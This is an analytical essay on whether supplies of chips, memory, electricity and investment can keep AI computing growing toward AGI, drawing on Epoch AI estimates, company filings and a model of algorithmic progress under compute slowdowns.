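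## Can the supply of chips and electricity keep growing?

Training and running AGI would require chips and the electricity to power them. The supply of both is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. But memory chips are scarce, and their manufacturers expect the shortage to last for years.

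### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast

In 2024 the largest training runs took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the figure was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest runs in 2030 would take 5 × 10²⁵ × 4⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examines whether such a run would be physically possible by estimating the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

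| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, one campus | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity, several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Runs of up to nine months | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

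An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The data estimate includes images and video as well as text. Latency matters because a model trains on its data in batches and must finish one before starting the next. In a larger model, each batch passes through more layers in sequence, and the chips have to exchange results at every layer, which causes a delay that adding chips doesn't remove.

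Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected electricity to run short first, followed by chips. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Using all of them at 40% of their top speed, a run of that size would have taken about a year.

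### Processors, packaging and memory

An AI chip combines a processor with several stacks of memory. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of advanced processor production in 2025. Other customers, such as phone makers, used most of the rest, so AI companies can get more processors by outbidding them.

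That will work for only a few years. If AI computing keeps growing 2.5 times a year and the computing power from each wafer rises by 44% a year, the rate at which the 2024 study expected chips to improve, the number of wafers has to grow about 1.7 times a year. By 2029, AI chips would need as many wafers as all customers used in 2025. Some of the newest AI chips also need TSMC's 3-nanometre process, where spare capacity could run out sooner. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

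After the processor is made, TSMC joins it to its memory in a process called CoWoS packaging. AI companies can gain little more capacity by outbidding other buyers, because the four designers already used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity in 2025. TSMC has responded by expanding quickly, from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. The plans described in the 2024 study implied only about 54,000 by then.

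A company that can't buy enough Nvidia chips can turn to another designer. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. That was twice the computing power shipped in the second quarter. But TPUs need the same kinds of advanced wafers, packaging and memory as Nvidia's chips, so buying them changes who gets the scarce parts more than it increases the total supply.

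Memory is currently the scarcest part. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made by stacking ordinary memory chips (DRAM) to move data faster. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make about 90% of the world's DRAM, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. These companies can switch production lines from ordinary memory to HBM, but HK01's *記憶體短缺至2030年* reports that each wafer of HBM takes the capacity of at least three wafers of ordinary DRAM.

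The shortage has raised the price of ordinary memory too. A standard 16-gigabit chip cost about $8.70 under contract in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026 (Sözcü, *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar*). SK Hynix had record quarterly revenue of $78.3 billion (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). By August 2026, manufacturers had already allocated much of their 2027 output, according to *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026).

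*SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage* (Roach, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive expects the shortage to peak in 2027 and continue until about 2030. The head of TeamGroup, a Taiwanese maker of memory products, thinks supply could catch up in the second half of 2028 at the earliest. HK01 reports that customers have reserved all of SK Hynix's capacity through 2029, but Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* reports only that long-term agreements cover more than half of the company's planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. Memory makers benefit when customers fear a long shortage, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion, but the fivefold price rise is hard to explain without a real shortage.

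New memory fabs take three to five years to build and bring into full production. SK Hynix's next large sites should start producing in volume in 2028 or 2029, and one $13 billion plant will not open until 2030. Manufacturers also have reason to expand cautiously, because demand may have fallen by the time a fab is ready. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns of overcapacity.

For now, AI companies can take memory that would otherwise go to makers of phones and personal computers. Engadget reports that AI data centres will already use about 70% of the world's DRAM in 2026. A Samsung executive expects high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to rise from 20% of DRAM production in 2026 to nearly 30% in 2027. HBM output would grow to about 1.5 times its 2026 level if total DRAM production stayed flat, or about 1.8 times if total production grew by a fifth.

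Using these numbers, we can roughly estimate that the shortage would slow the growth of AI computing power but come nowhere near stopping it. Between 2024 and 2025, sales of HBM rose about 1.9-fold, from $18 billion to $35 billion, while the computing power of new AI chips grew about 2.5-fold. Each dollar of memory therefore supported about 1.3 times as much computing as the year before. If computing per dollar of memory rises by the same factor in 2027, the computing power of new chips will grow 1.9- to 2.3-fold that year, doubling every 10 to 13 months instead of every nine.

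### Data centres and the grid

Developers can now turn empty land into a working AI data centre in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest operating site is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking. The record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power has doubled every seven months. This implies that computing power per watt doubles about every two years.

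Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Other developers mostly have to rent computing power from them or build their own data centers.

Chip supply probably limits China more than construction does. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Export controls may help American developers get chips by reducing competition for advanced packaging and memory. The controls would delay the first AGI only if a Chinese company would otherwise have built it.

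Connecting a large data center to the electricity grid often takes longer than building it. At the time of Epoch AI's 2024 study, a new transformer could take two years to arrive, a new US power plant waited about five years for a grid connection, and a long-distance transmission line took about ten years to build. Local utilities and regulators control most of these steps, and they sometimes object. When Amazon tried to buy 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania campus, two utilities tried to limit the purchase to 300 megawatts because they thought Amazon would avoid paying its share of the grid's costs.

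Developers can bypass the grid by generating electricity on site, which costs little compared with the chips. At the study's prices, a gigawatt of H100s costs about $17.6 billion, while a gas plant with the same output costs about $0.9 billion, or $2.5 billion if it captures its carbon dioxide. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, as the study assumes, chips that sit unused for a year lose about 29% of their value, or $5 billion per gigawatt. A company facing a year's wait for a grid connection could therefore save money by building its own plant, even at several times the usual price.

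Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but gas plants also need pipelines, which the head of NextEra, the largest US utility company, considers a possible obstacle. US gas capacity has expanded quickly before, with a net 250 GW added between 2000 and 2010. According to the study, however, supplying much more than 100 GW for AI would probably require an unprecedented effort.

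Another workaround is to train one model at several sites, each with its own power supply. The sites divide a batch of data between them and exchange results before the next batch. Signals would take about 0.11 seconds per exchange over an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. A 300-day run would allow 240 million exchanges, enough for about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, or 300 times the 2030 target.

The connections between data centres also have to carry enough data. With a single large network switch of the kind available in 2024, each exchange would take about five seconds, which would limit the training run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Using many switches, and the faster ones Epoch AI expected by 2030, would raise the limit above the target. The extra fibre and switches would cost little compared with the chips. Google had reportedly trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres.

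### The forecast in late 2026

More than two years later, most of the physical build-out matches or exceeds the study's expectations.

| Quantity | 2024 study | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS capacity, end of 2025 | About 54,000 wafers a month, from TSMC's plans | 65,000–75,000 |
| World stock of AI chips | 100 million H100-equivalents needed by 2030 | Over 15 million in January 2026 |
| Power at the largest site | 1–5 GW by 2030 | About 0.95 GW in September 2026 |
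| Largest training run | About 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, if growth stays on trend | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4, July 2025) |

If the world's stock of chips keeps growing 2.5 times a year, it will reach 100 million H100-equivalents in early 2028. Even at 1.5 times a year, it would get there by late 2030. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected 100 million by the end of 2027, while growth of 2.5 times a year would give about 87 million by then.

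The study calculated that the 2030 run would need about 6 GW, roughly 200 times the power used to train Llama 3.1, one of the largest models of 2024. The run would use 5,000 times as much computation, but the increase in power is smaller because the study assumed that chips would become more efficient and training runs would last longer. If the record for electric power at a single site keeps doubling every ten months, one site will reach 6 GW in late 2028. If the record for computing power keeps doubling every seven months, a site would have the 20 million H100-equivalents that the run needs at about the same time.

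We know less about the largest training runs, because companies have stopped publishing the details needed to estimate them. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run with a known estimate is xAI's Grok 4, though Ryan Greenblatt has speculated that Anthropic's Mythos took around 10²⁷ FLOP. If Grok 4 is still the largest, training compute has fallen behind the fourfold trend since July 2025. But it was well ahead of the trend then, and threefold annual growth from Grok 4 would still reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

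The forecast has been less accurate in how it ranked the constraints. In April 2025 Epoch AI again expected power to be the main problem. It projected that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 GW by June 2030, and thought companies would probably find enough chips and money (PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*). Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, also from 2025, lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible causes of a slowdown. In late 2026, the clearest worldwide shortage is of memory, which the 2024 study treated as part of chip manufacturing.

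### Why larger projects take longer

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would soon slow, even if no input ran out. A company that wants a little more computing power can rent it within days, but one that wants ten times as much as anyone has today may need a new power plant or even a new chip factory.

| What the developer needs | Scale of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
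| Its own chips | $30 million–$1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre and power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major fab upgrade | About $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced fab | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI expects investors to expand perhaps tenfold at a time, look at the returns and then decide whether to continue. The second phase of Colossus 1 needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a project a thousand times larger would cost about $10 trillion, and investors who paid for it all at once would lose an enormous amount if the resulting AI earned little. Each expansion takes longer than the last, so investors also wait longer to see the returns.

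Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, though later in the same article it uses eight months as its main estimate and treats four months as plausible. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing equipment at the time, and this was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that rate, it would have $1 trillion worth around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expects it to reach that amount around 2035, which implies average growth by a factor of about 1.5 a year.

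The slowdown hasn't reached the leading developers yet. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that spending on compute was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Developers can shorten the wait by applying for permits before they have the money, or by building a site in phases. The first phase of Colossus 1 took 122 days, though Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana will take four to five years. Investors may also fund larger increases if revenue grows quickly.

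OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI can also grow faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute from other users, since they used only 20–30% of it in 2025. But if their use grows 3.5-fold a year while the world's supply grows 2.5-fold, a 25% share will reach 100% in about four years. Their growth therefore has to slow towards that of the total supply before the end of the decade.

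That growth has slowed once already. The computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT's release, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on a forum, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–29. At that rate, an increase in scale like that of the roughly six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years.

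### Training, experiments and agents

In a 2025 paper on power demand, Epoch AI estimated that AI companies split their chips roughly equally among training new models, running experiments and running finished models for users (inference). The 2024 study assumed that a company could devote 80% of its compute to one large training run. If only a third is available, the company would need 2.4 times as many chips in total for the same run, and getting them would take about another year at the present rate of growth.

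The three uses also need different things. A large training run needs many chips with fast connections between them. Experiments can be smaller and run separately, but a company needs a great many of them to find better methods. Inference can run almost anywhere with spare power, but it depends heavily on memory.

Chips produce fewer tokens a second when requests are long. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read both the model's parameters and a record of the text so far. They can read the parameters once for many users, but each user has a separate record, which grows with the text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that if all the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 had run Kimi K2.6, a large open model, they could have produced 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests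 of 128,000. Agents often need the longer requests because they keep track of files, instructions and earlier steps.

Epoch AI estimates that inference capacity for a given model grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens grows about tenfold. The demand figure is very uncertain, partly because nobody outside the AI companies knows how large their models are. If both rates are right, demand relative to supply nearly triples each year, and the price of using the best models will rise. Older abilities should stay cheap, because the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

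The same source estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. If installed memory triples during 2027, the chips in place at the end of 2026 could run about a third as many, or 11 to 57 million frontier agents. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) made an earlier estimate in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* by comparing the tokens an AI company processes each day with the number a person effectively processes while reading, thinking and writing. They calculated 7 million digital workers, while the article's summary gives tens of millions, but both figures cover only the narrow set of tasks that AI could then do.

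An agent can work 168 hours a week, about four times as long as an employee, so tens of millions of agents could supply as many working hours as the US workforce. Today's chips could therefore run enough agents to matter economically if the agents could do most paid work, but not enough to replace most of the world's workers. A chip shortage would do more to limit how widely companies could use AGI than to prevent one of them from building it.

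### What is likely to run short first

Memory is probably the tightest constraint now and will likely remain so through 2027 and perhaps 2028. AI companies already use nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and have diverted much of the ordinary DRAM supply, and new fabs will make little difference before 2028. Packaging was just as tight in 2025, but TSMC has expanded its packaging capacity quickly and doesn't need to build a new advanced fab for each expansion.

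The case that electricity is the main limit is weaker worldwide but strong in some places. Generating power on site adds little to the cost of a project, and the record for power at a single site is still doubling every ten months. But power may be the tightest constraint for a developer whose site has no grid connection or gas pipeline. Electricity could become the main limit everywhere after 2028, when the largest sites would need several gigawatts each and new memory fabs should be producing.

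This ranking is more likely right than wrong, but the evidence has weaknesses. Most of the growth figures come from Epoch AI, which infers many of them from company revenue and satellite images, so one mistaken method could affect several figures. The predictions that the memory shortage will last longest come from companies that sell memory. So far, the shortage has mostly affected buyers outside AI. HK01, citing the research firm IDC, reports that personal computer shipments fell by more than a fifth in the third quarter of 2026, while the supply of AI chips kept growing. If the computing power of new AI chips rose more slowly during 2027 while developers were still willing to pay for more, that would be evidence that memory limits AI itself.

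## Can the money keep growing?

AI developers can add computing only while someone is willing to pay for it, and they must pay long before they know what it will earn. After a new data centre opens, the developer still has to train a model and find customers. Suppose a company doubles its capacity every year and pays for each expansion two years before it opens. It is always paying for four times the capacity that currently brings in revenue. Few businesses can do this from sales alone, so fast-growing developers depend on investors and lenders, who can change their minds within days. If they did, growth could slow even if chips and electricity were plentiful.

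### Spending and revenue in late 2026

The four biggest spenders, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, had capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) of about $410 billion in 2025. After the first quarter of 2026 they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, 77% more, according to figures the Financial Times compiled. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their plans as of October at $720–740 billion, almost unchanged, and their third-quarter spending at over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

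Figures for the AI developers used to come mostly from leaks. That changed for Anthropic in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. A week later it added its third-quarter results, which are described in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Auditors must check the annual accounts in a US prospectus but usually don't have to check the quarterly ones, though investors can sue over misleading numbers in either. The prospectus also gives a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) reports that the run rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion during October.

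OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (2026) summarises its long-term plans from a July presentation to investors. The best source for its latest cash burn, the amount by which spending exceeds the money coming in, is The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), which relies on unnamed people.

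| Figure | Period or date | Amount | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, four companies | 2025 | About $410 billion | Company accounts |
| Capital expenditure, four companies | 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company plans, October |
| Anthropic's revenue | January–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Prospectus |
| Anthropic's run rate | 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | Prospectus |
| OpenAI's revenue | July–September 2026 | About $10 billion | Press reports |
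| OpenAI's run rate | End of November 2026 | About $50 billion | Press report, conflicts with an earlier one |
| OpenAI's cash burn | 2026 | $45 billion | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI's cash burn | 2026–2030 | $278 billion | Presentation to investors |
| OpenAI's computing costs | 2026–2030 | $856 billion | Presentation to investors |

The $50 billion figure for OpenAI's annualized revenue comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), which reported no growth in two months. Axios had reported nearly $70 billion in September. The lower figure seems more plausible because the third-quarter revenue in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* is equivalent to only $40 billion a year.

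Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, about three times its revenue. But $94 billion of this was an accounting adjustment, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that can turn into shares. As the shares rose in value, so did what Anthropic owed, and accountants record that increase as a loss. The operating loss, which is a better guide to the business, was $567 million in the third quarter, or 3% of revenue.

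OpenAI's plan is much more demanding. The company expects $840 billion in revenue from 2026 to 2030, but also $856 billion in computing costs and $262 billion in other costs, which would leave it $278 billion short. In February it had told investors to expect only about $600 billion in computing costs, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Annual revenue would have to rise from $36 billion to $350 billion, or 77% a year for four years.

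EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's quarterly results were nearly 20% below its internal projections. If revenue stayed 20% below plan through 2030 and costs didn't change, the shortfall would grow by $168 billion, to $446 billion. The real increase would be smaller, because a company with fewer customers needs less computing. But the cash burn The Information reports for 2026 is already about 80% above an earlier forecast.

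### Who pays

Until recently, the four large companies could pay for their data centres from operating cash flow, the cash their ordinary business brings in. In the first nine months of 2025, their operating cash flow was $401.7 billion and they invested $257.4 billion. In the same months of 2026, the figures were $498 billion and $496.7 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Alphabet and Meta freed up some of the money by ending share buybacks, which had cost them over $66 billion in the same period of 2025, but they can't make that saving again. In the third quarter alone, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than they brought in, and only Microsoft had cash left over, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

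Companies can also borrow. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and that Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of debt in 2027. Lenders receive the same interest whether AI succeeds moderately or enormously, so they care mainly about whether the borrower can repay. Alphabet can reassure them with its advertising income, but reassuring them is harder for a young data-centre operator whose main asset is chips that lose value every year.

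Financing problems affect AI developers even when they borrow nothing themselves. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that some of its computing suppliers depend on outside financing. If that financing becomes scarce or expensive, capacity may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered", as quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026).

Suppliers sometimes finance their own customers. When Anthropic went public in November, it also sold about $26.0 billion of shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, as Anthropic (2026) announced. Critics call such deals circular because Nvidia, for example, invests in Anthropic, Anthropic spends money on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia's sales rise although no outside customer has paid for anything.

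For Anthropic the effect is small, since $26 billion is about 3% of the roughly $900 billion it has committed to spend, nearly all of it on computing. OpenAI has relied much more on suppliers. Amazon promised $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion of the $110 billion that investors pledged to OpenAI in February 2026, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Suppliers' money comes from selling chips and computing. In a downturn those sales would fall, and suppliers would have less to invest when their customers needed it most.

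OpenAI's latest private funding round was much smaller than its March round, which raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. In the autumn it hoped for $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion, but by November it had raised only $15 billion, at $1.25 trillion. Few private investors can put in tens of billions of dollars, and OpenAI has started working with banks to reach wealthy individuals and small investors. The two rounds total $137 billion, while OpenAI's cash burn for 2026 and 2027 is $85 billion, according to The Information's figures.

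The stock market is a much larger source. Anthropic's share sale raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Investors asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*). SpaceX, which owns xAI, had raised $85.7 billion in June (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of shares and Meta $95 billion. These four sales total about $360 billion, or half of the four large companies' capital expenditure for 2026.

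Anthropic can now pay its bills for some time without new investment. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sales added about $118 billion before fees. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that just over $70 billion of its commitments fall due within 12 months and more than $450 billion by 2030. Together, these funds would cover more than half of the amount due by 2030, before counting any revenue.

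But shareholders can turn against heavy spending. The four large companies lost about $900 billion in market value in one day after reporting their third-quarter results in late October, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Alphabet lost $500 billion of this, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year.

### Three more years at 77%

If capital expenditure keeps growing as fast as it did in 2026, it will reach 725 × 1.77³ ≈ $4,020 billion in 2029. To see whether the four companies could afford this, we can scale their operating cash flow for the first nine months of 2026 up to a full year, which gives $664 billion, and assume that it keeps growing at its latest rate of 24% a year.

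| Year | Capital expenditure | Operating cash flow | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $725 billion | $664 billion | $61 billion |
| 2027 | $1,283 billion | $823 billion | $460 billion |
| 2028 | $2,271 billion | $1,021 billion | $1,250 billion |
| 2029 | $4,020 billion | $1,266 billion | $2,754 billion |

The companies would need almost $4.5 trillion of outside money in three years. If US output is now about $32 trillion and grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, their spending would rise from a little over 2% of output in 2026 to about 11% in 2029. Their 2029 spending would roughly equal what all American businesses now invest in buildings, equipment, software and research.

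The $725 billion includes spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leaves out other big investors in AI, such as SpaceX, which plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua. Correcting for either would not make the 2029 figure look affordable.

Growth will therefore almost certainly slow before 2029, but it is unclear by how much. LaC News24 reports that Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about 60% more than the four plan for 2026. If the four spent only their cash flow, the total would be about $1.3 trillion in 2029, less than a third of the projection. To reach $2 trillion, their spending would have to grow by 40% a year. To fund that without outside money, their cash flow would have to grow by 44% a year, nearly twice as fast as it does now.

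### Is it a bubble?

Spending on AI is a bubble if it depends on future revenue that won't arrive. If data centres and chips last five years and investors want a return of 10% a year, every $100 of investment has to bring in about $26 a year after running costs. The $410 billion from 2025 would have to earn $108 billion a year, and the $725 billion from 2026 another $191 billion.

Judging by Business Standard's figures, the 2025 investment may pay off. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue rose by 103% in a year to $30.7 billion, and Amazon's cloud revenue rose by 39% to $46 billion. Together they now take in about $114 billion more a year than they did in the third quarter of 2025. That is before electricity and staff costs, and some of it comes from AI developers who are spending their investors' money. But it excludes Microsoft's fast-growing cloud business and whatever the companies earn from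 using AI in their own products. Paying off the larger 2026 investment will take considerably faster growth.

AI companies' sales have beaten most earlier forecasts. The optimists' best example is Anthropic, which now takes in more revenue in a month than the $4.6 billion it took in during all of 2025. Nolan reports that Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on computing bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long-term contracts. The loss also includes $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations, without which the company would have made a profit. A developer that breaks even while growing this fast can pay for much of its own expansion.

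Sceptics can point to OpenAI, whose third-quarter operating loss of $13.5 billion exceeded its revenue, according to Financial Times figures cited by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. If its run rate stays at $50 billion, its 2027 revenue will be $50 billion, but steady growth towards its 2030 target would require about $64 billion.

Anthropic's growth has been uneven. A source told Reuters that its revenue run rate had passed $65 billion at the end of July, so it grew by at most 9% in August and September together, then by 14% in October alone. If the October pace held for a year, revenue would grow almost fivefold, while the August and September pace would raise it by about 70%. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue growth between the second and third quarters, and rivals may force further cuts. According to Mint's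 *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*, Goldman Sachs analysts don't expect the company to bring in more cash than it spends in any full year before 2030.

Chip rental prices could help settle the argument. In the third quarter Anthropic was paying extra for capacity at short notice, which suggests that developers wanted more than they could get. At the start of December The Information reported that unsold servers and falling rental rates were raising doubts about demand for Nvidia's chips. If rents for the newest chips keep falling while developers' revenue is flat, there are probably more chips than customers will pay for, but if rents recover and cloud revenue keeps accelerating, the shortage of customers was temporary.

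Cuts in planned spending would also be informative, but only if weak demand caused them. Microsoft lowered its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October because suppliers delivered capacity late, so that cut is not evidence of a bubble. The most convincing evidence for the optimists' view would be operating cash flow growing as fast as capital expenditure for several quarters. So far, operating cash flow has grown by 24% while capital expenditure has nearly doubled.

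The evidence fits a slowdown better than a collapse. Customers are spending tens of billions of dollars on AI, which they wouldn't do if the products were useless, but revenue across the industry isn't growing fast enough to support another three years of 77% growth. A sharp fall remains possible because investors pay for what they expect AI to earn, and expectations can change much faster than revenue.

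### How belief in AGI moves the money

Suppose an investor thinks an AI developer would be worth $10 trillion if it built AGI soon and $1 trillion otherwise. At an 11% chance of AGI, the developer is worth about $2 trillion (0.11 × 10 + 0.89 × 1). At 6%, it is worth about $1.5 trillion. Experts' forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, yet a drop of five percentage points in the investor's estimate cuts the company's value by almost a quarter.

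Anthropic's valuation moved by hundreds of billions of dollars in October. Some investors lowered their estimates from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week (Saini and Wang, 2026, *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*), and some on Wall Street later suggested $1.1 trillion (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz). The shares sold at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion and ended their first day near $1.8 trillion. Investors were also reacting to higher borrowing costs and the company's accounts, so changing beliefs about AGI explain only part of these movements, perhaps a small part.

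A developer's valuation determines how much computing it can afford. Raising $100 billion means giving new investors about 5% of a company worth $2 trillion, but about 8% of one worth $1.1 trillion. When investors believe that AGI is near, developers can raise money cheaply and buy more chips. Their models then improve faster, which seems to confirm the investors' belief. A disappointing model could instead lower share prices, leaving developers with less computing and slowing their progress.

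In such a downturn, several sources of money would probably shrink together. Chipmakers would sell less and so have less to invest in their customers. Lenders would worry about the resale value of chips, and private investors would offer less once the shares of listed rivals had fallen. The largest companies' other businesses would provide some protection, because people would still shop on Amazon and advertisers would still pay Google. Long-term contracts would also slow the decline, though a developer that ran out of money could default on them and leave its suppliers with the debt.

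The belief that AGI is near can also discourage investment. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). Tom's Hardware notes that some experts suspect OpenAI had another reason, which was how the stock market would value a company with such large losses. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development the same month, but two months later the company's stock-market debut raised more money than any before it. For now, the prospect of AGI seems to attract more investment than it discourages.

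High spending is weaker evidence that AGI is close because forecasts and investment influence each other. Some investors put money into AI because respected forecasters expect AGI soon, and those forecasters assume that computing will keep growing, which depends on the same investors. A forecaster who treats their investment as confirmation is partly counting the same opinion twice.

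## How far would slower growth in computing push the date back?

Slower growth in computing could delay AGI by a few months or by more than a decade, depending mostly on how close AI is to AGI when growth slows.

### Why better methods also need computing

Some forecasts treat algorithmic progress as a separate source of growth, which would continue even if the supply of chips levelled off. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume instead that it depends on compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. The first equation in their model is

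Y = F(A × C)

where Y is METR's 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is the gain from algorithmic progress, so A × C is effective compute. The second equation describes how quickly methods improve:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute a developer spends on experiments, λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. As methods improve, A^β rises and lowers the growth rate, so a developer has to keep increasing E to maintain it. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. If λ and β are equal, methods improve as fast as experimental compute grows. If experimental compute stops growing, the yearly percentage improvement gradually shrinks towards zero.

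Between 2019 and 2025, compute and the time horizon both grew at fairly steady rates. Combining this with the two equations, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the growth rates are proportional:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

Growth rates here are measured on a logarithmic scale. Compute that grows fourfold a year doubles twice a year, so at half that growth rate it would double once a year. The time horizon would then take twice as long to double.

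This formula leaves out human researchers, but adding them changes little. With estimates for OpenAI, whose staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. More importantly, the formula works only if AI can't make up for scarce computing by doing the research itself.

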